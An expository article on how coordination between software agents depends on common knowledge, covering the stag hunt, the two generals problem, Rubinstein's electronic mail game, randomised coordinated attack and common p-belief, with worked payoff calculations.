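# How AI cooperation fares when shared observations are not common knowledge

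## Common knowledge, mutual knowledge and shared observations

Software agents that work together often act on something they have all observed, such as a message or a log entry. Suppose two agents, A and B, run a delivery service and must either both switch to a new routing plan or both keep the old one. A log entry announces the switch. Both agents read it, but neither can tell whether the other has. Each knows about the switch, but they lack common knowledge of it. A group has common knowledge of a fact when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Philosophers, game theorists and computer scientists have studied this condition since the 1960s because some kinds of joint action are impossible without it.

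### The stag hunt and its threshold

A and B are playing a stag hunt, a game named after a passage in Rousseau where hunters can catch a deer only if everyone stays at his post, and any of them may run off after a passing hare. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) values a hare at 3 whatever the others do, a share of the deer at 4, and hunting deer alone at 0. For A and B, keeping the old plan is the safe action, and switching plans is the risky one because it benefits an agent only if the other switches too.

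Only differences from the safe payoff matter, so set that payoff to 0. Let M be the gain to each agent if both switch, and L the loss to an agent that switches alone. An agent that gives probability p to the other's switching expects pM − (1 − p)L from switching and 0 from keeping. Switching is worth it when pM is at least (1 − p)L, which rearranges to

p ≥ q, where q = L/(L + M).

With M = 1 and L = 2, the threshold q is 2/3. An agent that is 60% confident its partner will switch expects 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 from switching and should not switch. At 70% it expects 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 and should switch. Skyrms's hunters have M = 1 and L = 3, so their threshold is 3/4. Whenever L is larger than M, the threshold is above one half, and an agent that thinks its partner is equally likely to switch or not will choose the safe action. Game theorists then call the safe action risk-dominant, even though both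 agents would do better if both took the risk. The threshold can be very high. *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) studies two generals for whom a joint attack is worth 1 and a failed attack brings a large loss. If that loss is 99, each general must be 99% sure that the other will attack.

Both agents switching and both keeping are equilibria, because neither agent gains by deviating alone. The payoffs therefore don't determine what each agent should do, which depends on what it expects of the other. Suppose A believes that B reads nine log entries in ten. If B switches whenever it has read the entry, that is enough for A to switch. But B will switch only if it thinks A is likely enough to switch, which depends on what B thinks A expects of B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) traces the same regress for a couple who have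 lost each other in a department store, an example from Thomas Schelling. Common knowledge that both will go to the same floor would end the regress. It is harder to say whether anything weaker would be enough.

Beliefs about the partner don't always matter this much. *Evolution and the Social Contract* (Skyrms, 2009) describes two men in a rowing boat. If they sit side by side with one oar each, a lone rower sends the boat in circles, so each should row only if the other does, as in a stag hunt. If they sit one behind the other with a pair of oars each, and a hot dinner is waiting across the lake, each should row whatever the other does.

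The prisoner's dilemma reverses the incentives of that second boat, because each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. In Skyrms's version, a player whose partner cooperates gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, and a player whose partner defects gets 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. Learning that the partner means to cooperate therefore gives a player no reason to cooperate back. A shared observation can still help if it reveals a defection and so triggers punishment in later rounds, or if it verifies that the partner has committed itself in advance, as when two programs read each other's source code.

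Punishing defection leads back to the stag hunt. Skyrms supposes that each round has a 0.6 chance of being followed by another, which makes 2.5 rounds on average. Players choose between always defecting and a "trigger" strategy, which cooperates until the partner defects and then defects for good. Two trigger players each earn 3 a round, or 7.5 in all. An unconditional defector who meets a trigger player earns 4 in the first round and 2 a round afterwards, or 7 in all. Compared with always defecting, the trigger strategy gains 0.5 if the partner also plays it and loses 1 if the partner always defects. It is therefore the better choice when the probability that the partner plays it is above 1/(1 + 0.5), which is again 2/3.

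| Payoff to one agent | Both cooperate | Cooperates alone | Holds back alone | Neither cooperates | Threshold q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching plans (M = 1, L = 2) | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, one round | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | none |
| Prisoner's dilemma, repeated with chance 0.6 | 7.5 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 2/3 |

Writers on AI risk draw a corresponding distinction between miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, and conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists unequal information as a possible cause of both.

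### Knowledge about knowledge

A program can "know" something in a sense that implies nothing about minds. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) start from a processor's local history, which consists of what it began with and what it has observed since. The processor knows a fact if the fact holds in every situation that it cannot tell apart from the actual one.

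Formally, take a set of possible worlds and treat a fact F as the set of worlds in which it is true. For each agent i, sort the worlds into cells, so that two worlds share a cell when i cannot distinguish them. The knowledge operator Kᵢ turns F into another set of worlds:

- Kᵢ(F), "i knows F", holds in a world if i's whole cell there lies inside F.
- E(F), "everyone knows F", holds where Kᵢ(F) holds for every agent i.
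- Eⁿ(F) applies E to F n times over. Where it holds, F is mutual knowledge of order n.
- C(F), common knowledge of F, holds where Eⁿ(F) holds for every n.

Four possible worlds are enough to model the delivery agents' situation. In the first, which is the actual world, someone has posted the entry and both agents have read it. In the second only A has read it, in the third only B has read it, and in the fourth there is no entry. Let F be the fact that the entry exists. Both agents know F, but A cannot rule out the second world, where B has not seen the entry and thinks there may not be one. So A does not know that B knows F. The agents have mutual knowledge of F of order 1, but not of any higher order.

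*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) turned this sort of reasoning into a general test. F is common knowledge exactly when it contains every world that can be reached from the actual world in a series of steps, where each step goes from one world to another that some agent cannot distinguish from it. In the log example, two steps lead to the world with no entry, which lies outside F, so F is not common knowledge.

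Aumann needed the definition for a theorem about beliefs. If two people start from the same prior probabilities, and their current estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, then the estimates must be equal. Knowing each other's estimates is not enough, as his example with four equally likely states shows. The event is "state 1 or state 4", and the true state is 1. One person learns only whether the state is among the first two or the last two, and estimates 1/2 either way. The other learns only whether the state is 4 and, since it is not, estimates 1/3. Each knows the other's estimate, but they still disagree. The second person cannot rule out state 3, in which the first would think the second's estimate might be 1. The second therefore doesn't know that the first knows the second's estimate, and this one missing level of knowledge is enough to allow the disagreement.

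An endless list of conditions looks like a lot to ask of a finite agent. There is a more compact definition, which treats common knowledge as a fixed point. C(F) is the largest set of worlds X that satisfies

X = E(F ∩ X).

In words, common knowledge of F is a situation in which everyone knows both that F is true and that they are in this very situation. (The definition takes the largest solution because the empty set also solves the equation.) Halpern and Moses think this is closer to how common knowledge comes about, since nobody learns the infinitely many levels one at a time. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1996) argue in *Common knowledge revisited* that infinity is not the real obstacle. If every agent has only finitely many possible internal states, common knowledge is the same as mutual knowledge of some high but finite order, and it can be just as unattainable.

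David Lewis had already described a finite way to establish common knowledge in *Convention* (1969), although his account is strictly about reasons to believe rather than knowledge. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reconstruction, common knowledge of F needs a basis, such as an announcement in front of the whole group. Everyone knows that the basis holds, anyone who knows this can tell that everyone knows it, and the basis gives everyone reason to conclude that F. Lewis adds that the agents must know that they share standards of reasoning and background information, since otherwise none of them could work out what the others will conclude.

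A closely related idea is a public event, which cannot happen without everyone knowing that it has. For such an event, F and E(F) are the same set, so applying E again changes nothing, and F is common knowledge whenever it happens. Aumann's example is something that happens while two people are both present and see each other there. The log entry is not a public event, because it can exist without either agent having read it.

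### What an announcement adds

The muddy children puzzle shows that the upper levels of the chain can change what agents do. In a group of children, k have mud on their foreheads. Each child sees the others' foreheads but not their own. Their father says, "At least one of you has mud on your forehead", and then repeatedly asks whether any of them knows that their own forehead is muddy. The children reason perfectly, tell the truth and answer at the same time. They all say no the first k − 1 times, and the muddy children all say yes the k-th time.

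With one muddy child this is obvious, since that child sees only clean faces. If Alice and Bob are both muddy, each sees the other's mud, so both say no to the first question. Alice then reasons that if her own forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and said yes. He didn't, so she must be muddy. Bob reasons the same way, and both say yes to the second question. A third muddy child adds one more round of the same argument.

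Halpern and Moses prove that without the father's statement the children would go on saying no forever, even though every child can already see that someone is muddy when k is 2 or more. A lone muddy child who has heard no announcement cannot work out that it is muddy, so it would say no. Alice therefore learns nothing from Bob's "no", and the same reasoning extends to every larger number of muddy children. Alice and Bob both know that someone is muddy, but Alice thinks she may be clean, in which case Bob would see no mud. More generally, before the father speaks the children have mutual knowledge of order k − 1, but they need order k. His statement gives them order k and every order above it.

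In the muddy children puzzle, the father's announcement helps the children only because he makes it to all of them together. Halpern and Moses point out that telling each child the same thing privately, without the others noticing, would not have helped. Likewise, sending identical messages to two software agents' private inboxes is not equivalent to a public announcement. When processors share a memory and their knowledge depends on its contents, anything one of them knows is common knowledge, so all the levels of group knowledge are equivalent. The levels become distinct when each processor has its own memory and they communicate over a network. A shared log may look like shared memory, but it works like separate memories if agents read it at different times or skip parts of it.

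How many levels agents need depends on the task. For the muddy children, k levels are enough. Fagin and colleagues report that no finite number is enough for two generals who must attack together or not at all, and whose messengers may not get through. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) describes a similar difficulty for players who weigh gains against losses.

### Three ways a shared observation falls short

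Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating. If agents want the same thing, one can announce what it will do and the others can follow. This is reasonable up to a point, but the agents have to observe the announcement together, and that can go wrong in three ways.

If each message fails to arrive with probability ε, a sender that hears nothing back cannot be certain that its partner received anything, though it may still be confident. An agent p-believes a fact when it gives the fact a probability of at least p. Common p-belief replaces "knows" with "p-believes" at every level in the definition of common knowledge, and is the natural weaker standard to try.

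The agents' records may differ. Halpern and Moses give the example of a database with copies at several sites. The sites commit a new transaction at slightly different times, and until all of them have, their histories are inconsistent. This can be worse than a lost message, because an agent can allow for lost messages if it knows they occur, but an agent that assumes every log matches its own may be confidently wrong about what the others have recorded.

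One agent's context may also be hidden from the other. A and B may both have the same entry, and each may know that the other has read it, but A may also have an instruction, hidden from B, to ignore unsigned entries. The agents then fail to meet Lewis's requirement of shared background. Differences in training can cause the same failure. Hammond and colleagues trained one GPT-3.5 model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Both models received descriptions of the road scene from a third model. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training.

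Evidence on how much these shortfalls matter comes from mathematical proofs about idealised agents, experiments with people and language models, and faults in working agent systems.

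## Proofs that lost messages can block coordination

In 1978 the computer scientist Jim Gray described two generals who will win a battle only if they attack together, but who can communicate only through a messenger the enemy may capture. Computer scientists call this the coordinated attack problem, or the two generals' problem. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum point out in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026) that it was the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable.

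### Two generals and a messenger

Halpern and Moses put the two divisions on hilltops, with the enemy in the valley between them. A division that attacks alone will lose, so neither general will attack unless he is sure the other will too. The messenger normally takes an hour to cross, but he may get lost in the dark or be captured. The generals have made no plans beforehand, so neither attacks if no message gets through.

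Suppose every message arrives. General A sends General B a message to attack at dawn. A doesn't know that B has received it, so B sends an acknowledgement. But B can't tell whether the acknowledgement arrived, so A has to acknowledge that in turn. However long they continue, whoever sent the last message can't be sure it arrived.

A cleverer protocol won't help either. Suppose each general follows a deterministic protocol, meaning that what he has seen so far, including his clock, determines what he does next. Suppose also that the protocol guarantees the generals attack together or not at all, and that they sometimes do attack. Of all the possible sequences of events that end in an attack, take one in which the fewest messages arrive beforehand. At least one message must arrive, because with no messages nobody attacks. If the last message to arrive, and any sent after it, had been lost,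 its sender would have seen exactly the same things and would still attack. The other general would attack too, because the protocol never lets a general attack alone. But this attack would follow fewer messages than the minimum, which is a contradiction. So a deterministic protocol can rule out a lone attack only if nobody ever attacks under it.

The proof holds however rarely messages are lost, because the sender still cannot rule out a loss. It applies to a link that loses one message in a billion just as it does to one that loses half of them.

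Halpern and Moses trace the failure to a lack of common knowledge, which a joint attack requires. If A attacks, he also attacks in every other situation that looks the same to him, because his protocol is deterministic. B attacks in each of those situations too, because the protocol is correct. So A knows that both generals are attacking, and by the same reasoning, so does B. Since the joint attack cannot happen without both generals knowing that it is happening, it is a public event and therefore common knowledge.

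Messengers cannot create this common knowledge. Each delivery adds at most one level of mutual knowledge of A's intention, so k deliveries give the generals at most k levels, and common knowledge requires infinitely many. Halpern and Moses prove more generally that, in any system where messages may fail to arrive, a fact is common knowledge at a given time only if it would also have been common knowledge then had no message arrived.

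Some coordination is still possible. If everyone can see the same clock, then at 5 o'clock it is common knowledge that it is 5 o'clock. Two delivery agents that share a clock, and whose developers instructed both to "switch plans at 5", can switch together without exchanging messages. But they cannot use the unreliable link to agree on a new time.

The generals can also accept a small risk of attacking alone. Halpern and Moses note that, if message losses follow suitable probabilities, some protocols make it very likely that when one general attacks, the other does too. For example, suppose each messenger independently fails with probability 0.01. If A sends three messengers and attacks whether or not they arrive, and B attacks if at least one arrives, then A attacks alone one time in a million.

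Whether the generals can coordinate also depends on the pattern of losses. *Back to the Coordinated Attack Problem* (Godard and Perdereau, 2021) makes only one assumption about how messages are lost, that the generals' two simultaneous messages never both fail. Under that assumption, it identifies exactly which patterns of loss make the problem unsolvable. The problem is easy to solve, for example, if only B's messages can be lost, since one message from A is then enough.

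### The electronic mail game

Unlike the generals, most agents don't need certainty to act. An agent in a stag hunt will take the risky action if it is sure enough that others will join. But Rubinstein found a game in which no number of confirmations is enough to make agents take the risky action, although a few might be expected to suffice.

When the delivery agents A and B play this game, the roads are in either an ordinary state or a changed state. The old routing plan is better in the ordinary state, and the new plan is better in the changed state, but only if both agents use it.

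| Payoff to one agent | Both keep | Switches alone | Keeps alone | Both switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary state (probability 0.51) | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Changed state (probability 0.49) | 0 | −2 | 0 | 1 |

These are Rubinstein's payoffs with M = 1 and L = 2. The probabilities come from the worked version in Vanderschraaf and Sillari's *Rubinstein's Proof* (2022), which uses a gain and a loss that are each twice as large.

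Only A observes the state. If it is ordinary, the programs send nothing. If it has changed, A's mail program automatically sends B a message. B's program confirms it, A's program confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message is lost with probability ε = 0.01, and the exchange stops at the first loss. On average the programs send 100 messages, including the lost one. Each agent then sees how many messages its own program sent and chooses whether to keep the old plan or switch.

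Start with A in the ordinary state, and assume that it keeps.

When B has received nothing, either the state is ordinary (prior probability 0.51) or the state has changed and A's first message was lost (prior probability 0.49 × 0.01 = 0.0049). B is therefore 99% sure that the state is ordinary and that A is keeping. Even if A were certain to switch in the other case, switching would earn B −1.97 on average, while keeping earns at least 0.99, so B keeps.

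Next, take A when it has sent one message and heard nothing back. Either the message went missing, with probability ε, or it arrived and B's confirmation went missing, with probability (1 − ε)ε. Given the silence, the probability that A's own message went missing is

ε / (ε + (1 − ε)ε) = 1/(2 − ε) = 1/1.99 ≈ 0.5025.

If it did, B has received nothing and keeps, as the previous step showed. Suppose, as the best case for A, that B switches if the message arrived. Then switching earns A

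0.4975 × 1 − 0.5025 × 2 ≈ −0.51,

and keeping earns 0. So A keeps, even though it knows that the state has changed.

The same calculation applies to B when it has sent one confirmation and heard nothing more. Its confirmation was lost with probability 0.5025, in which case A is in the position just described and keeps. Switching earns B at most −0.51, so B keeps too.

The same argument works for any number of messages. Suppose that both agents keep whenever their programs have sent fewer than n messages. If A's program has sent n, then B's has sent n − 1 with probability 0.5025 and n otherwise. B keeps if its program has sent n − 1, so A should keep. If B's program has sent n, then A's has sent n with probability 0.5025 and n + 1 otherwise. A keeps if its program has sent n, so B should keep. By induction, neither agent ever switches, even though there is a 90% chance that at least ten messages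 get through once the state has changed.

As a result, each agent averages only 0.51, all of it earned in the ordinary state, whereas common knowledge of the state would let each earn 1. If they could bind themselves in advance to a rule that A switches if the state has changed and B switches if it has received anything, A would average about 0.985 and B about 0.995. But the rule is not an equilibrium, because an A that has sent one message and heard nothing would rather not switch. When A sends its first message, it is 99% sure that the message will arrive, which would be enough for it to switch if no reply were due. Once a reply is due and doesn't come, A's confidence that the message arrived falls to just under half.

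The argument's first step assumed that A plays the safe action in the ordinary state, and Rubinstein's result covers only equilibria where this holds. With these payoffs there is another equilibrium, in which both agents always switch. If B is going to switch in the ordinary state, A gets 0 there whether it keeps or switches, so A has no reason to deviate. This equilibrium hardly counts as coordination, since the agents' actions don't depend on the roads.

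The induction also needs a condition on the payoffs. An agent that hears nothing back believes with probability (1 − ε)/(2 − ε) that its last message arrived. Switching is hopeless if this is below the threshold q, so the condition is

q > (1 − ε)/(2 − ε).

Here q is 2/3 and the right-hand side is 0.4975. The right-hand side is below one half for every ε above zero, so the condition holds for any imperfect link whenever L is larger than M, which makes the safe action risk-dominant in the changed state.

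With a lower threshold, the induction can fail at A's first message. Let M = 2 and L = 1, so that q is 1/3, and suppose that B switches if it has received anything. If A has sent one message and heard nothing, switching now earns it 0.4975 × 2 − 0.5025 × 1 ≈ 0.49 on average, so it should switch. The simple rule that failed before is now an equilibrium, although never switching is still one too. For thresholds between 1/3 and 1/2, whether the induction works depends on how often the link loses messages. At q = 0.4, for example, it works only if the link loses more than a third of them.

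Economists have also studied variations of the game with less artificial communication. *Faulty Communication* finds that coordination still fails when the timing of messages is more realistic, and when more than two players hold public meetings but never all meet at once. It may also fail when players choose whether to communicate. However, Coles and Shorrer's *Correlation in the Multiplayer Electronic Mail Game* finds that players may be able to coordinate if the arrivals of their messages are sufficiently correlated, because a player who receives a message can then be more confident that it reached the others.

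### Uncertain delivery times

Common knowledge can fail even when every message arrives. Halpern and Moses show this with a message that arrives either instantly or after a fixed delay, say one second. Both agents know this, and the message carries no timestamp. If A sends it at noon, A knows one second later that B has it. But B may have received it only then, in which case B can't rule out that A also sent it then. B therefore has to wait another second to be sure that A knows it arrived. This means A has to wait until two seconds past noon to know that B knows that A knows that B has the message. Each further "A knows that B knows" takes another second. After an hour the agents have 3,600 of these levels and still lack common knowledge. With a delay of one millisecond, they would gain levels a thousand times faster but still never reach common knowledge.

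The delay itself does not prevent common knowledge. If every message took exactly one second, and both agents knew it, A's message would be common knowledge at one second past noon. The same is true if the agents share a clock and A writes the time of sending into the message.

Common knowledge is difficult to achieve because it has to begin for everyone at the same instant. If a fact is common knowledge, everyone knows that it is, so when it becomes common knowledge, something must change in every agent's local history. Halpern and Moses prove that no new common knowledge can arise in a system with even slight uncertainty about when processors start up and how long messages take, and every practical system without a perfect shared clock has such uncertainty. Strictly speaking, the result also covers people. The muddy children do not all take in their father's statement at precisely the same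 moment, so it never becomes common knowledge among them.

Measuring round-trip times doesn't solve this problem, as Gonczarowski and Moses show in *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2024). Suppose agents A and B have clocks that may disagree, and they exchange messages until they establish that a round trip takes three seconds. Messages take one second in one direction and two in the other, but neither agent can tell which direction is slower. If the delays were swapped, A would observe the same things at the same times, and B would observe the same things one second later. So if a fact had become common knowledge before the swap, it would now become common knowledge for A at the same time as before and for B one second late. That is impossible, because common knowledge has to begin for both agents at once.

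Gonczarowski and Moses think there is something wrong with the definition of common knowledge. Under it, nothing said in a video call is common knowledge when the call ends, because internet delays fluctuate, yet it is hard to see why the participants shouldn't act as though it were. Halpern and Moses had noticed the same tension, since working systems reach agreement all the time even though the theorem seems to rule it out.

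### Weaker kinds of common knowledge

Halpern and Moses answer in part that most joint action doesn't have to be simultaneous. They define weaker notions of common knowledge by replacing "everyone knows now" in the fixed-point equation X = E(F ∩ X) with a condition that is easier to achieve.

| Kind of common knowledge | When each agent must know | Joint action it supports | Communication that can produce it |
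|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | At the same instant | Simultaneous | Exactly known delays, or timestamps and a shared clock |
| Within δ | At some point in an interval of length δ | Actions at most δ apart | Broadcasts that reach everyone within δ of one another |
| Timestamped | When its own clock reads T | Action at T on each agent's clock | Limited delays and clocks that roughly agree |
| Eventual | At some time or other | Actions that everyone takes sooner or later | Messages that always arrive, however late |

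As an example of timestamped common knowledge, suppose messages take at most two seconds and the agents' clocks differ by at most one second. A sends a message stating that it was sent at 12:00:00 on A's clock and is due by 12:00:03 on both clocks. When its own clock reads 12:00:03, each agent knows that the message has arrived, and knows that the other knows this when the other's clock reads 12:00:03, and so on. Timestamped common knowledge is the same as ordinary common knowledge if the clocks always agree exactly, and it guarantees common knowledge within δ if they stay within δ of each other.

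Halpern and Moses also describe when agents can safely act as if they had common knowledge. Suppose A treats its message as common knowledge as soon as it sends it, and B does so as soon as it receives it. A is then wrong for up to a second. Halpern and Moses call this pretence internally consistent if neither agent could ever observe anything that reveals the error. In that case, a designer can often treat the system as though everything in it were synchronized. This is unsafe if an action during that second depends on the message actually being common knowledge.

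When message delays have no upper bound, agents can reach eventual common knowledge but not common knowledge within δ, for any δ fixed in advance. They can partly overcome this limitation if the delays follow a known probability distribution. For a task called Ordered Response with exponentially distributed delays, *Probable Approximate Coordination* (2023) improves substantially on the best that agents can do when they know nothing about delivery times.

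The results above concern late messages, but when messages may never arrive, even the weaker notions of common knowledge don't let the generals coordinate an attack. Halpern and Moses prove that over such a link, no protocol in which a general ever attacks can guarantee even that the other will eventually attack too. The earlier argument of removing the last message still works, because if one general would attack without it, the other must also attack without it.

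However, two agents can still use an unreliable link to coordinate a stop. Halpern and Moses give an example in which two processors with synchronised clocks each send "OK" every second, for as long as all the OKs due so far have arrived. If one goes missing, the processor that was expecting it stops sending, so within a second the other one misses an OK as well. It is then common knowledge within one second that something has gone wrong, however bad the link is. Two delivery agents could use this to stop a risky operation within a second of each other. They couldn't use it to guarantee a joint start, because the signal to act has to be a missing OK. A single lost message also halts work that was going well.

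### Common knowledge without simultaneity

Gonczarowski and Moses instead change the definition of common knowledge. They tie each agent's knowledge to an event in its own history, such as sending or receiving a message, rather than to a moment common to all agents. A fact F is common knowledge between A-as-it-sends and B-as-it-receives if, when A sends the message, A knows F and knows that B will eventually receive the message, that B will then know F, that B will then also know that A knew F when sending it, and so on without end. Where knowledge doesn't change over time, this is equivalent to the usual definition.

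They illustrate the idea with a carrier pigeon that takes between seven and eight hours and always arrives. The contents of its note are common knowledge in the new sense, even though sending and receiving are not simultaneous. This depends on a condition they call co-occurrence, which means that in every possible history, either all of the chosen events happen, at whatever times, or none of them does. They prove that sending a message makes its contents common knowledge between sender and receiver exactly when sending and receiving co-occur, that is, when delivery is certain.

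The new definition also predicts behaviour better than the old one in some games. Suppose two generals want to attack at sundown and need an hour to prepare. Around noon, the first general learns that conditions are good and sends an emissary to the second. The emissary is certain to arrive but may take anywhere from one to two hours, and neither general has an accurate clock. Common knowledge in the old sense doesn't arise before sundown, so generals who waited for it would never attack. Yet there is an equilibrium in which the first general prepares when the emissary leaves and the second prepares when the emissary arrives. If the penalty for a failed attack or wasted preparation is infinite, then for a large family of such games, an equilibrium with a joint attack exists exactly when the generals can reach common knowledge in the new sense early enough. If the penalties are finite, a probabilistic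 version of this condition applies instead.

Gonczarowski and Moses say explicitly that none of this helps in the electronic mail game, where A may send a message that B never receives. Choosing a later pair of events doesn't help either. If A waits for B's first confirmation, for example, that confirmation may be lost after B has received the message, so B's event happens and A's does not. Every cut-off leaves such a gap, and the induction covers them all. For agent systems, the difference between late and failed delivery therefore matters more than the difference between fast and slow links.

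### Randomised coordinated attack

The impossibility proof for the generals assumed deterministic protocols. Varghese and Lynch showed in the 1990s that agents can do better by tossing coins, if they accept a small chance of disagreement.

In their version, each agent starts with a vote, 1 for switching and 0 for keeping, and the agents exchange everything they know in R rounds. If any vote is 0, everyone must keep. If all the votes are 1 and every message arrives, everyone must switch. Otherwise the agents may do either, but the probability that they act differently must be small for every possible pattern of lost messages. Aspnes's lecture notes, *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020), state an important restriction that the pattern of losses must be independent of the coin tosses, so an opponent may choose which messages to destroy but must do so without seeing the results of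 the tosses.

The algorithm uses a key and an information level. The key is a whole number from 1 to R that one agent picks at random and attaches to its messages. Each agent keeps its own information level, which starts at 0. The level rises to 1 when the agent has heard from everyone, directly or through others, to 2 when it knows that all the others have reached level 1, and so on. After the last round, an agent switches if it knows that all the votes are 1 and its level is at least as high as the key. Otherwise it keeps.

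Suppose A and B both vote 1 and have ten rounds. Every message arrives for six rounds, which brings both agents to level 6. In round 7, A's message reaches B but B's message to A is lost, and nothing arrives after that. B ends on level 7 and A on level 6. Both switch if the key is 6 or lower and both keep if it is 8 or higher, so they disagree only if it is exactly 7, which has probability 1/10. Final levels never differ by more than one, so with R rounds the probability of disagreement is at most 1/R, whichever messages are lost. But an opponent who knew the key could choose when to cut the link and cause a disagreement every time.

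Lynch had remarked that the algorithm depends on what the agents know about one another's knowledge. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum make this exact by proving that an agent is on level n precisely when it knows that the group has order-(n − 1) mutual knowledge of the votes but does not know that the group has order-n mutual knowledge of them. The key is therefore in effect a randomly chosen order of mutual knowledge that the agents require before they switch. If the agents fixed that order in advance, an opponent could always ensure that one agent reached it and the other fell just short.

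Varghese and Lynch also proved that no algorithm can push the probability of disagreement below 1/(R + 1), which left a small gap. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum closed it in June 2026 by raising the bound to 1/R, so the algorithm is optimal. To see why for two agents, let d be the highest probability of disagreement they allow, and suppose both vote 1. If no messages arrive, each agent must keep with probability 1, because the other's vote might be 0. Now let all the messages of round 1 arrive, then those of round 2, and so on. Each added round can raise either agent's probability of switching by at most d, because its two messages can be added one at a time. An agent that can't see a difference switches with the same probability as before, and the other agent's probability must be within d of that. After R complete rounds both agents must switch with probability 1, so R increases of at most d must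 add up to 1, which means d is at least 1/R.

With a bound of 1/R, getting the risk down to 1% takes 100 rounds. Sending three copies of a message did much better, but only because losses were assumed to be independent, whereas the 1/R guarantee covers every pattern of loss. If at least one message gets through in every round, Lehnherr and Rajsbaum's lower bound drops to a constant times 3 to the power −R, though they don't show that any algorithm achieves this.

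The guarantee is an average over the possible keys, which matters for agents that reconsider before they act. An agent whose level exactly equals the key can tell that its partner may be one level behind and about to keep. If it then weighed its own gains and losses, it would face the same sort of doubt as a player in the electronic mail game whose last message has gone unanswered. The algorithm is therefore safer when run by programs that simply follow the rule.

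## How much shared belief coordination needs

In the electronic mail game, two agents can have a hundred levels of mutual knowledge that the roads have changed and still keep the old plan. The number of levels is therefore a poor measure of how close a group is to common knowledge. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, proposed a better measure, which keeps the infinitely many levels but requires less than certainty at each.

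### Common p-belief

Their measure, common p-belief, requires only a probability of at least p at each level of the chain. Like common knowledge, it has a finite test. An event is evident p-belief if, whenever it happens, everyone assigns it a probability of at least p. A fact is common p-belief exactly when some evident p-belief event has happened and, whenever that event happens, everyone assigns the fact a probability of at least p.

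Suppose A sends B a single message that the roads have changed. The message arrives with probability 0.99, and B is not expected to reply. Whenever it arrives, B is certain that it has and A is 99% sure, so its arrival is evident 0.99-belief. Both agents then also know that the roads have changed, so this fact is common 0.99-belief.

In a strict equilibrium, any agent that deviates alone does strictly worse. Monderer and Samet proved that for every strict equilibrium of a game with finitely many players and actions, there is some p below 1 such that, whatever information the agents have, they have an equilibrium in which they play their parts in the strict one whenever the game's payoffs are common p-belief. The required p depends on the payoffs. Shin, Rob and Morris (1995), in *p-Dominance and Belief Potential*, call an equilibrium p-dominant if each agent's action is best whenever that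 agent is at least p sure that the others will play their parts. For the delivery agents, both switching is 2/3-dominant, so common 2/3-belief that the roads have changed is enough to support an equilibrium in which both switch.

Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, give a short proof that a cooperative equilibrium exists. They require each agent to switch whenever it p-believes that the payoffs are common p-belief, let it choose freely otherwise, and take an equilibrium of this restricted game. An agent that has to switch is at least p sure that the other has to switch too. Switching is then its best action, so the same strategies are still an equilibrium without the requirement. The theorem doesn't rule out other equilibria, and the agents may still settle on the one in which nobody ever switches.

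For two agents with threshold q, common q-belief is also necessary, provided the safe action is always best when the roads have not changed. In any equilibrium, an agent that switches must be at least q sure that the other is switching, so "both switch" is an evident q-belief event. Oyama (2015) shows in *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs* that in the equilibrium with the most risk-taking, agents take the risky action exactly where the good state is common q-belief.

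Common p-belief requires more than A p-believing that B p-believes that A p-believes the fact, and so on up the chain. Morris (1999), in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, shows this with six equally likely states. The fact holds in states 1, 2 and 3, and the true state is 3. A knows the state exactly, while B knows only that it is 1, 3 or 4. B is two-thirds sure that A 0.6-believes the fact, because A does so in states 1 and 3. B is also two-thirds sure that A 0.6-believes that B 0.6-believes it, because that holds in states 3 and 4. But B assigns a probability of only one-third to both being true. Taken separately, the statements in the chain all hold at p = 0.6, but the fact is not common 0.6-belief.

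The restriction to finitely many actions also matters. Morris and Shin describe two friends who meet somewhere along a street, with an open-air bar for dry days at one end and a restaurant for wet days at the other. The host sees the weather, and the visitor has a forecast that is wrong one time in a hundred, so the weather is common 0.99-belief. Each friend's best spot is the average of the places where the other might be, weighted by probability. If the visitor's dry-day and wet-day spots are a distance d apart, the host's best spots are 0.98d apart, and the visitor's best replies to those are 0.98 × 0.98d apart. For the friends' plans to be consistent, this last distance must equal d, so d is zero and they meet at the same spot in all weathers. If they could choose only between the bar and the restaurant, a 1% error rate would do little harm. Agents should therefore find it easier to coordinate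 on one of a few fixed plans than on an exact price or quantity.

Agents can have similar trouble choosing when to start. Suppose A sends B a message that arrives either immediately or after one second, with equal probability. The agents have no shared clock, and each loses more per second by working alone than it gains per second by working with the other. If B starts y seconds after receiving the message, A does best to start y + 1 seconds after sending it, when B is certain to have started. But if A starts x seconds after sending the message, B does best to start x seconds after receiving it, when A is certain to have started. No x and y satisfy both x = y + 1 and y = x, so neither agent ever starts.

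### Why further confirmations don't help

In the electronic mail game, the best candidate for an evident p-belief event is "B has received A's first message". B is then certain of the event, and so is A if it has received a reply. Without a reply, A gives the event a probability of (1 − ε)/(2 − ε), which is 0.4975 when ε is 0.01. The change in the roads is therefore common 0.4975-belief as soon as one message arrives.

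Later messages never raise that figure. For any higher p, if A has heard nothing back, it doesn't p-believe that B has received the message. If B's first confirmation has gone unanswered, B in turn doesn't p-believe that A has heard back, and so on up the chain. This is why the induction works when q is above (1 − ε)/(2 − ε) and fails when it is below.

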